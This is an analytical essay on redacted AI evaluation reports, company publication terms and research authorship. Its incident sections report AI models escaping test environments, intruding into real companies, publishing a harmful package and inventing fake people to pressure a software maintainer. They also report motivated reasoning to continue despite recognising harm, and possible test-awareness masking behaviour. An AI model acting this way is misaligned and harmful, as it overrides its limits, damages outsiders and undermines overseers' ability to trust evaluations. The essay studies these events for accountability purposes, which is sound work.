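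METR was unusually frank about how the companies could still influence the result. They could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR noted a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR also objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

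Leaving out a weak claim is normal scientific caution, provided favourable claims meet the same standard. METR's decision to avoid prominent comparisons between the companies is harder to judge. A ranking could have disadvantaged whichever company disclosed most, and fear of coming last might have deterred some companies from taking part. But without comparisons, a company that protects the public better than its rivals gets no credit, and regulators cannot tell which company needs their attention first.

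### Why silent exit biases the result

Each company could also leave the pilot without public notice at any time before it approved the use of its information. The private reports came before that approval, so a company could have read METR's findings about it and then left.

Suppose 100 companies join a series of such pilots, and 20 of them have a serious safety problem. Half of those 20 leave after seeing their private reports, while only 4 of the other 80 leave, for unrelated reasons. The public reports then cover 86 companies, 10 of which have the problem. Readers see a rate of about 12 per cent instead of 20, even though every sentence in the reports is true.

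If the evaluator had to announce departures, leaving would look suspicious. Of the 14 companies that left in the example, 10 had a serious problem, so a reader could infer a 71 per cent chance that any one of them had such a problem. Companies might therefore insist on silence about departures, and some might refuse to join a pilot without it.

An evaluator could instead publish the number of departures without names. In the example, readers would then know that 10 of the 86 remaining companies had a problem and that 14 had left, so the rate among all 100 must lie between 10 and 24 per cent. This would work less well in practice, because there are so few leading developers that readers could easily guess which one had left.

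A company's option to leave at any point up to the last step can influence a report even if no company uses it, because an evaluator who knows about the option has a reason to word the private findings gently. All four companies that METR named stayed, but the public cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. METR stands by its conclusions, although it says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and wants clearer disclosure standards in future. Departures are already handled better under the flattery contract, since researchers may keep using data that a departing partner has shared.

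### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR studied one company in much more depth for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

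Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers.

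From these figures alone, an outsider could defend almost any answer between "slightly faster" and "nearly three times as fast". METR settled on about twice as fast, partly because of evidence it could not publish. Anthropic had a unilateral right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still state its broadest conclusions freely and disclose which findings depended on redacted material.

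METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not. According to Bot Mutiny, it had to withhold material including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts and possible bottlenecks. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid, much as the average in the flattery example revealed the missing topics.

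Some readers inferred that the redacted evidence was stronger than the public evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), takes METR to be implying this. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. The redacted evidence probably supports a figure near two, but readers have no reason to think it would settle the question.

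Brinsa describes a case in which an accurate public sentence omitted important information. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up the company's research but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

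The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it. Public estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so the redacted evidence could show who is right.

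METR reports that Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. This is plausible for estimates of algorithmic progress, which might show a rival where to look, but it is hard to test. Information that helps competitors is commercially valuable, so a company would want to hide it whether or not it worried about the pace of AI development. Three weeks before METR's report appeared, Anthropic had written that its evaluators would share both evidence and reasoned conclusions. In this case, the public got the conclusions but only a minority of the most informative evidence.

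### The request from the UK Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR safety report. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that the committee would also accept the missing material in another form, and that it wanted to know the basis for each redaction.

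Anthropic refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company gave one reason for all the redactions: the information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. It called the loss of verification a trade-off that it continues to assess.

In a letter of the same title (2026), sent that day, Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for keeping commercial secrets out of a publication, but not for keeping them from a committee that has to judge the risks to the country.

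Byrne is right that a company can protect information from competitors without withholding it from Parliament. But Anthropic has some reason to worry, because a committee can publish what it receives. In December 2018, another Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. As a compromise, the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, could read the full report and tell the committee how well the withheld evidence supports METR's conclusions. This would resemble the reanalysis of the Six Cities study, in which outsiders checked confidential records without publishing them.

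### OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research and Transluce

OpenAI negotiated different publication terms with Apollo and Transluce, two of its embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms, and Transluce published its own. The table compares both sets of terms with METR's two agreements.

| Agreement | What the company may withhold | What the evaluator may disclose about it | Unusual condition |
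|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot | Any non-public information about itself | Any redactions, though METR noted only those it considered highly relevant | Companies could leave silently |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | None comparable |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
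| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No results on internal-only models |

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess. Apollo's terms stop OpenAI from redacting material merely because it is embarrassing, but OpenAI may still redact confidential evidence that supports an embarrassing conclusion.

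The condition on employees' statements relies on attestation, a formal confirmation from the company. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for a week. If the system's records show the failure, Apollo can publish it. If the only evidence is the engineer's memory, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the statement. This prevents Apollo from publishing rumours and makes it hard for OpenAI to deny later what it has formally confirmed. But it gives OpenAI the most control over matters that nobody wrote down. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers won't learn what the employee said.

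METR's report on Anthropic shows that such statements can add information that benchmark scores don't contain. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. The researcher's view helps balance METR's own guess that AI accounted for most of it.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only on released models. If it found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception by the internal model, it could not include that result in its public report. The absence of reported problems with internal models is therefore no reassurance that there are none. This is a serious restriction, because one of the main reasons to place evaluators inside a company is to examine models before their release.

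The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's managers cannot keep an unwelcome result from the people who oversee them. Because the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, however, its reading of the full report does not replace a check by outsiders.

Transluce, Apollo and METR can all describe how redactions limit their work, and this may be the most valuable right any of them has. Byrne knew what to ask for largely because METR had said publicly that most of its best evidence was missing. However, Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

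### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Companies restrict what their employees may tell evaluators, in addition to setting publication terms for what evaluators may repeat. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

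OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three researchers it dismissed "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak, METR's contact in the Hugging Face investigation, wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with the evaluators. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their open letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety before its short-term interests.

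Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. But both accounts suggest that employees who talk to evaluators as part of their job need a written list of what they may share, agreed before the first conversation. Without one, the safest choice for employees is to say little, and the evaluator's report will be less detailed even if the company redacts nothing.

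### A publication clause for the flattery study

The partners could add an eighth clause to their contract:

8. Publication: The university and the institute write the report. The developer receives it 21 days before publication and may comment in writing, and the researchers publish its comments as an appendix. The developer may remove personal data, unrepaired security weaknesses and material that it marked as confidential when it handed it over. It must give a reason for each removal, and the researchers mark the place and describe what kind of information is missing. The developer may not remove a conclusion, an overall flattery rate or the fact that it refused a request. It may delay publication once, by at most 45 days, to repair a fault that could harm users. The institute keeps a complete copy for any later reanalysis. The report names every partner that signed the contract, including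 any that left. The developer will not discipline employees for giving the researchers information that the annex allows them to share.

The developer's lawyers would probably object most to the ban on removing the overall rate, because that is the number newspapers will print. The researchers should insist on the ban, but they could agree to merge small topics into larger groups if one topic's rate would reveal a real secret, such as an unannounced product.

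### A checklist for reading a redacted report

- Find out which rights the company had. If the report doesn't mention any, allow for the possibility that the company approved the text.
- Write down the evidence you can still see for each conclusion. Where little remains, you are relying on the evaluator's judgement, so look at its independence and its past criticism of the same company.
- Be most careful with conclusions that something is absent. METR found no clear bottlenecks that would slow Anthropic's progress, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.
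- Look for questions that disappeared along the way. Halfway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on it.
- Compare the participants with the companies you would expect to see, and check whether any could leave without notice.
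- Check whether any outsider read both versions. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its own pilot risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could see what the public would miss.
- Compare the reason for the redactions with the kind of material that is missing. Commercial secrecy is a good reason to withhold a training method, but a poor one to withhold how often a product harms its users.
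- Check the dates. Anthropic received the unredacted assessment on 22 October, two weeks before publication, according to Faisal. After a much longer gap, find out whether people still use the system that the evaluators tested.

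## When a test causes harm or reveals a fault

Under the fifth clause of the flattery contract, each partner pays for damage that its own staff cause through negligence. This rule is harder to apply when harm has several causes than when one partner makes a single mistake. In 2026, for example, AI models taking security tests broke into the systems of real companies. The developer, the firm that built the tests and the models' own behaviour all contributed.

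### The misconfigured tests at Anthropic

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had reached the internet and entered the real systems of three organisations.

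In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of text in an invented company's network. Irregular, an outside testing partner, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither company noticed. The models were also running without the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests.

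One model took several hundred rows of data from a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Another, Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed within about an hour. It used what it obtained to enter a security firm's systems. The third broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day the search began, and identified the three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, although it was still trying to reach one of them when it published its account on 30 July. The other two had not detected the intrusions.

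In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, so the affected organisations had gone at least six months without a warning. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a model's tendency to act as its makers intend). In September it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding signs that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to establish what Claude believed.

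The second verdict is more believable, partly because it rests on experiments and partly because it reflects worse on Anthropic's product. The first was still useful, because waiting six weeks for a full analysis would have left the affected companies exposed. An early notice should report the facts without drawing a conclusion about the cause.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Outside testers who work with reduced safeguards must now keep the environment offline by default, check it before every evaluation and confirm that the task has a solution. They must also monitor runs live and state limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("you do not have internet access"), because an order still applies if someone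 leaves a connection open.

### Who is responsible to the injured company

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a good rule for engineers, but it doesn't settle who would have to pay. The Record reported that the summer's incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards, and no court appears to have answered them yet.

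Laws against hacking mostly punish people who knowingly or intentionally enter a system without permission. Testers who believed their environment was sealed probably had no such knowledge or intent, and a model cannot be a defendant. An injured company would more likely sue for negligence, and would have to show that the testers owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused its loss. Anthropic's own account lists precautions that either company could have taken, including checking the connection beforehand and reading the logs more thoroughly.

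Suppose a test destroys a company's records at a cost of £100,000, and a court finds the developer 40 per cent responsible and the builder of the environment 60 per cent. In English law, the company can usually recover the full sum from either of them. If the developer pays it all, it can claim £60,000 from the builder. A contract between the two can change those shares but cannot take away the company's right to sue. The rules differ among American states.

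The company could still lose its negligence claim, because courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses, and much of the harm from an intrusion is staff time and lost business. But testers will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger, now that several developers have reported such incidents.

The partners studying flattery should therefore extend their fifth clause to cover damage to outsiders that more than one partner helped cause. They could split the cost equally until an investigator determines each partner's share, up to a limit that the public institute can legally accept.

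### Two accounts of one test

The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident in the same week. It happened in the institute's own environment, which was intentionally connected to the internet.

| | Anthropic's incidents | The UK institute's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Test environment | Built by Irregular | The institute's own |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open by choice |
| Instructions | Said there was no internet access; set no limits on where to search | Did not forbid using the internet against outsiders; some wrongly ruled out the intended solution |
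| Discovery | A search of old transcripts | A security alert during testing |
| Known harm | Intrusions into real companies, with data taken | Limited effects; no resulting harm found |

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. On 28 July they noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped every run within an hour. Models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert harmful code into a stranger's software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

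The institute published its report on 4 August, after notifying the code-hosting service GitHub and working with it to remove what the model had left behind. It admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also reviewed its earlier tests, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

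On 23 October the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. They had agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group read versions without the sensitive details. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the institute's findings. The institute had the raw chain of thought for every model it studied, including OpenAI's, but lacked detailed information about training. Anthropic had that information for its own models and had also examined their internal activity for its September assessment.

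UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls Anthropic's analysis independent. The two teams wrote separate reports but shared and discussed findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two studies done without contact.

The institute's team tested whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. Models on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, and the team edited that summary before letting the model continue in a simulation. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the team also added a section telling it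 not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 30 per cent.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 treated ordinary facts, such as the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, as proof that the maintainer was simulated, and its clearly invalid arguments all favoured continuing. The researchers suspect that training had too strongly rewarded finishing tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

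Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same basic facts, with unauthorised actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two analyses. Both found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model they compared, and that newer models behaved this way much less. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test.

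The institute's figures come from 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 per cent, or one run in 300. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

If Mythos 5.1 never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5 did, it would have to suspect a test more than 99 per cent of the time to attack only once in 300 runs. That is possible, especially as a model may not write its suspicions down, but a real improvement probably accounts for some of the fall in attacks. Anthropic has some direct evidence of improvement from a kind of experiment that only the developer can run, in which adding alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test.

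The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. When Anthropic recreated its own earlier incident for the September assessment, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30 per cent. That scenario had no permitted solution, and Anthropic counted different actions from the institute. A reader who saw only the institute's figure of 0.3 per cent could conclude that the fault had almost disappeared, whereas Anthropic's 30 per cent suggests that it remained serious. Each organisation could find out how much of this gap comes from the scenarios by running the other's test.

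Both investigators had a stake in the findings. The institute had chosen the risky set-up and Anthropic had made the model, so each could have gained by emphasising the other's part. But both acknowledged faults of their own. A third opinion is still worth having, and both have asked METR for one.

METR's agreement with Anthropic covers the four earlier incidents. It runs for eight weeks, may be extended, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information. For the British incident, the institute said in October that it was sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published either review. It can work faster on narrower questions, and published a brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack with the nonprofit Redwood Research five weeks after OpenAI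 disclosed the attack.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that the institute had not received Anthropic's next model before its release. Whatever the reason, a tester who expects to lose access after reporting an incident has less reason to report one promptly.

### Faults that several developers share

The fault also appeared outside Anthropic's models. In the institute's scenarios, six of eight models from two developers sometimes tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 per cent of runs, but this figure is hard to interpret because the model usually wrote that the results it was seeing were fabricated. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the institute's findings from testing that model before its release. Meta and Google have also disclosed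 incidents in which their models entered real systems.

A researcher who finds such a fault in one company's model has to decide whether to warn the others, and in what order. Software security has an established procedure for this, called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a weakness privately to the maker, and they agree on a deadline. Both publish when the maker has a repair ready or the deadline passes. Google's security researchers normally allow 90 days. Without a deadline, a maker could leave the weakness unrepaired indefinitely. When several makers are affected, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all of them and keep them to one date.

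Keeping a secret among many companies is difficult. In June 2017 researchers warned chip makers about Spectre and Meltdown, weaknesses in most modern processors. The companies planned to announce them together on 9 January 2018, but the news came out six days early. Some makers of affected software learned of the weaknesses only then.

AI researchers have borrowed the software-security practice of reporting a fault privately before publishing it. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published 90 days later. But the practice doesn't suit many AI faults well. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code and test the correction, whereas an AI developer may have to retrain a model and can then show only that the behaviour has become rarer. Similar training can also produce the same fault in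 models from companies that share no code.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI. Researchers would describe each flaw on a standard form, recording the system and version, what happened, how to reproduce it, how often it occurs and whom it might affect. Developers would run programmes that accept reports of other flaws as well as security weaknesses, and would offer a safe harbour that legally protects researchers who follow the rules. A central body would pass each report to every developer whose system might have the same flaw, so researchers would not need to find the right contact at each company.

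Such a body would hold a valuable collection of unfixed weaknesses, so it would need strong security of its own. It would also have to sort urgent reports from trivial ones. Keeping reports of flattery secret has little benefit, since users can protect themselves once they know that a chatbot agrees too readily, and attackers gain almost nothing from knowing it. Secrecy matters much more for a method of defeating safeguards against weapons questions, because attackers could use it. The form should therefore ask whether publishing the report would help an attacker, and only reports that would help one should have to wait.

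Only parts of this system existed by late 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement lets its members warn one another but excludes outside researchers. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a September 2025 post, written with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on adapting vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards. OpenAI publishes notices about its own models' misbehaviour, and Anthropic is setting up a regular process for doing so. The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models to the AI Office. None of these arrangements requires anyone to tell a rival whose model may have the same fault.

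### Five more clauses for the flattery contract

A flattery test looks harmless, but suppose the chatbot can send email. A researcher pretends to be a patient who wants to stop a medicine, and the chatbot agrees and writes to a real clinic to cancel the prescription. The partners should decide beforehand who stops the test and who telephones the clinic. They could add these clauses:

9. Containment: Before each set of runs, the institute checks that the chatbot cannot contact real people or change outside systems, and the developer repeats the check separately. The instructions state the limits as orders. A monitor stops any run that crosses them.
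10. Incident lead: The institute names an incident lead and a deputy, one of whom is always on call. Either may stop all tests without asking the board.
11. Notification: A partner that discovers an incident tells the others within 24 hours. The lead warns any outsider affected within three days, even if the cause is unknown, and the partners publish the basic facts within 30 days. A warning does not count as an admission of liability. If other developers' systems may have the same fault, the researchers may send them a report when they send the developer its copy.
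12. Logs: The partners keep all transcripts, settings and network records for at least a year after the last test, and longer if an investigation is open. This overrides the duty in clause 7 to delete confidential material within 60 days. The developer preserves the tested version of the chatbot for the same period.
13. Investigation: Each partner may investigate and publish its own account, under the publication rules in clause 8. For any incident that affects an outsider, an investigator whom the partners chose before testing began also receives the complete records and may question staff. The partners share the cost equally, and none of them may end the investigation early.

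## Sharing credit

The flattery contract now has thirteen clauses, but none settles whose names go on the report. Authorship is a reward for work, since universities consider publications when they hire and promote. It also shows readers who is responsible for mistakes. In a small team, the same few people do the work and answer for it, but in a joint programme the doctoral student who ran most of the tests may need the reward most, while only the developer's engineers can answer for the usage records.

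### Four criteria and fourteen roles

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes a definition of authorship that many journals outside medicine also follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

1. A substantial contribution to the idea or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
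2. Drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content.
3. Final approval of the version that the journal will publish.
4. Agreement to be accountable for the whole work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Raising money, general supervision or language editing alone does not qualify someone as an author. People who meet only some of the criteria belong in the acknowledgements. But everyone who meets the first criterion must have the chance to meet the second and third, because otherwise a professor could exclude a student by never sending them the draft.

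The third criterion is hard to satisfy in a large group. If each of 500 authors has a 98 per cent chance of approving the text by the deadline, the chance that all of them approve it in time is 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. Large projects therefore tend to treat silence as approval, and some of their authors have probably never read the paper.

The fourth criterion doesn't require every author to understand every part, but authors should be able to say which colleague is responsible for each. The summary and detailed analysis of the government network's third testing exercise attributed one result to different models. With a list of who wrote which part, readers would have known whom to ask.

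CRediT, a scheme of 14 contributor roles, is meant to provide such a list. It became a US national standard in 2022, according to *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)* by NISO, the American body for information standards. The table shortens the definitions in NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* and adds examples from a study of flattery.

| Role | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Ideas and overall aims | Proposing to measure flattery |
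| Methodology | Designing the method | Asking each question with and without the user's opinion |
| Software | Writing and testing code | The program that sends the questions |
| Validation | Checking that results can be reproduced | Rerunning the other team's tests |
| Formal analysis | Statistical and other formal techniques | Calculating the flattery rate |
| Investigation | Running experiments, collecting data | Running the tests, rating replies |
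| Resources | Supplying materials, computing or tools | Opening the research accounts |
| Data curation | Annotating, cleaning and keeping data | Removing names from donated conversations |
| Writing – original draft | The first draft, including substantive translation | Drafting the report |
| Writing – review & editing | Critical review, comment and revision | Correcting the draft |
| Visualization | Presenting the data | Drawing the charts |
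| Supervision | Leadership and mentoring | Guiding the doctoral student |
| Project administration | Managing and coordinating | Keeping the timetable |
| Funding acquisition | Obtaining money | Applying for the grant |

NISO did not design the 14 CRediT roles to determine who is an author. The roles also don't show how much each person did, so "investigation" covers both someone who rated ten replies and someone who ran tests for a year. Some journals let contributors add "lead", "equal" or "supporting", but the team chooses these labels itself and editors can hardly check them. With 5,000 authors, a full statement would need up to 70,000 entries, and few people would read it.

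### Service and alphabetical order in physics

ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at CERN, give members authorship for service to the experiment, whether or not they worked on the particular paper. A newcomer to ATLAS usually qualifies after about a year, including at least 80 working days on a technical task such as calibrating part of the detector, and is then named on nearly every ATLAS paper. CMS has a similar rule. ATLAS lists authors alphabetically by surname and CMS by country and institute, so for years CMS papers listed physicists from Yerevan, Armenia, first.

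The rule encourages people to do dull work that every analysis needs. It also produces very long author lists. The repository White Rose Research Online has a 2025 ATLAS paper by Aad, Aakvaag, Abbott and 2,934 others. In 2015 the two experiments combined their data to measure the mass of the Higgs boson, and the resulting paper had 5,154 authors. Castelvecchi wrote in Nature's *Physics paper sets record with more than 5,000 authors* that the article and its references filled nine pages, and the list of authors and institutions filled another 24.

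Times Higher Education left papers with more than 1,000 authors out of its 2015 world rankings because they distorted the results. A university with a single physicist on such a paper could gain as many citations from it as one with fifty. Early-career researchers have more to lose, because a student who spent three years on one analysis gets the same authorship credit as thousands of colleagues who did not work on it.

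In its reply to a survey, the management of ATLAS acknowledged that people outside particle physics have difficulty assessing what an individual member did. Conference talks are one of the few visible signs of a member's contribution, and many members were dissatisfied with how the collaboration allocated them. The management began a year-long review of the allocation. The survey cannot show how many people lost jobs because of the allocation, but a hiring committee that cannot tell 3,000 authors apart has to rely on letters from senior colleagues.

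Alphabetical order matters more in a short list, where readers assume that the first person did the most. Einav and Yariv (2006), in *What's in a Surname?*, found that economists, who usually list authors alphabetically, were more likely to get tenure in leading departments if their surnames came early in the alphabet. They found no such effect in psychology, where authors mostly appear in order of contribution.

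CalLat, a much smaller group of theoretical physicists, has experimented with an author order that protects junior members. Those without a tenure-track post are listed first, in order of their contribution, and the senior members follow alphabetically. This gives the most visible credit to the people whose careers it can change. It also requires the group to agree on who contributed most, which is practical for a dozen people but not for 3,000.

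### Authorship for a task or a question

BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models that researchers at Google and elsewhere published in 2022, had a simpler rule. Anyone could submit a task through a public website, and contributors whose tasks were accepted could become authors. The organisers and the people who built the software were also authors. The paper had 450 authors from 132 institutions and contained 204 tasks, on subjects from chess to social bias.

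The offer of authorship attracted people who would never otherwise have joined a company's project, and it cost the organisers no money. A student with one good idea could appear on a widely cited paper. But someone who wrote a task in an afternoon got the same authorship as someone who spent months on one, and had no further reason to maintain it. *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (Suzgun et al., 2022) selected a harder subset of the tasks and excluded dozens that had too few examples. This is only weak evidence that contributors did the minimum, since a small set of handwritten examples can be good work.

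BigScience, the volunteer collaboration that built BLOOM, tried to show who had done what. Its paper names the BigScience Workshop, then nearly 400 people grouped into categories such as data, engineering and evaluation. One person can appear in several categories, most of which are ordered alphabetically by first name. The first category, "major contributors", lists people without whom BLOOM would not have happened or who spent more than 20 per cent of their time on BigScience. They appear in random order, except that Teven Le Scao was placed first.

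People whose employers support the project can more easily give it a fifth of their time, or one day a week, than those who volunteer in the evenings. Fewer than half of the 1,000 or more participants are on the list at all. The working groups partly made up for this by publishing their own papers, so more people could be first authors.

For Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult academic questions that appeared in Nature in 2026, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI promised authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. They also offered 5,000 dollars for each of the best 50 questions and 500 dollars for each of the next 500, half a million dollars in all. Nearly 1,000 people contributed. Unlike many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath, they knew from the start which organisations were behind the test. The paper names the two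 organisations and a contributors' consortium as its authors and lists the individual names separately.

The organisers accepted only questions that leading AI models had failed, which lets mistakes through. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong official answer, and the models can solve 80 per cent of the sound ones. The screen removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 per cent to 21 per cent.

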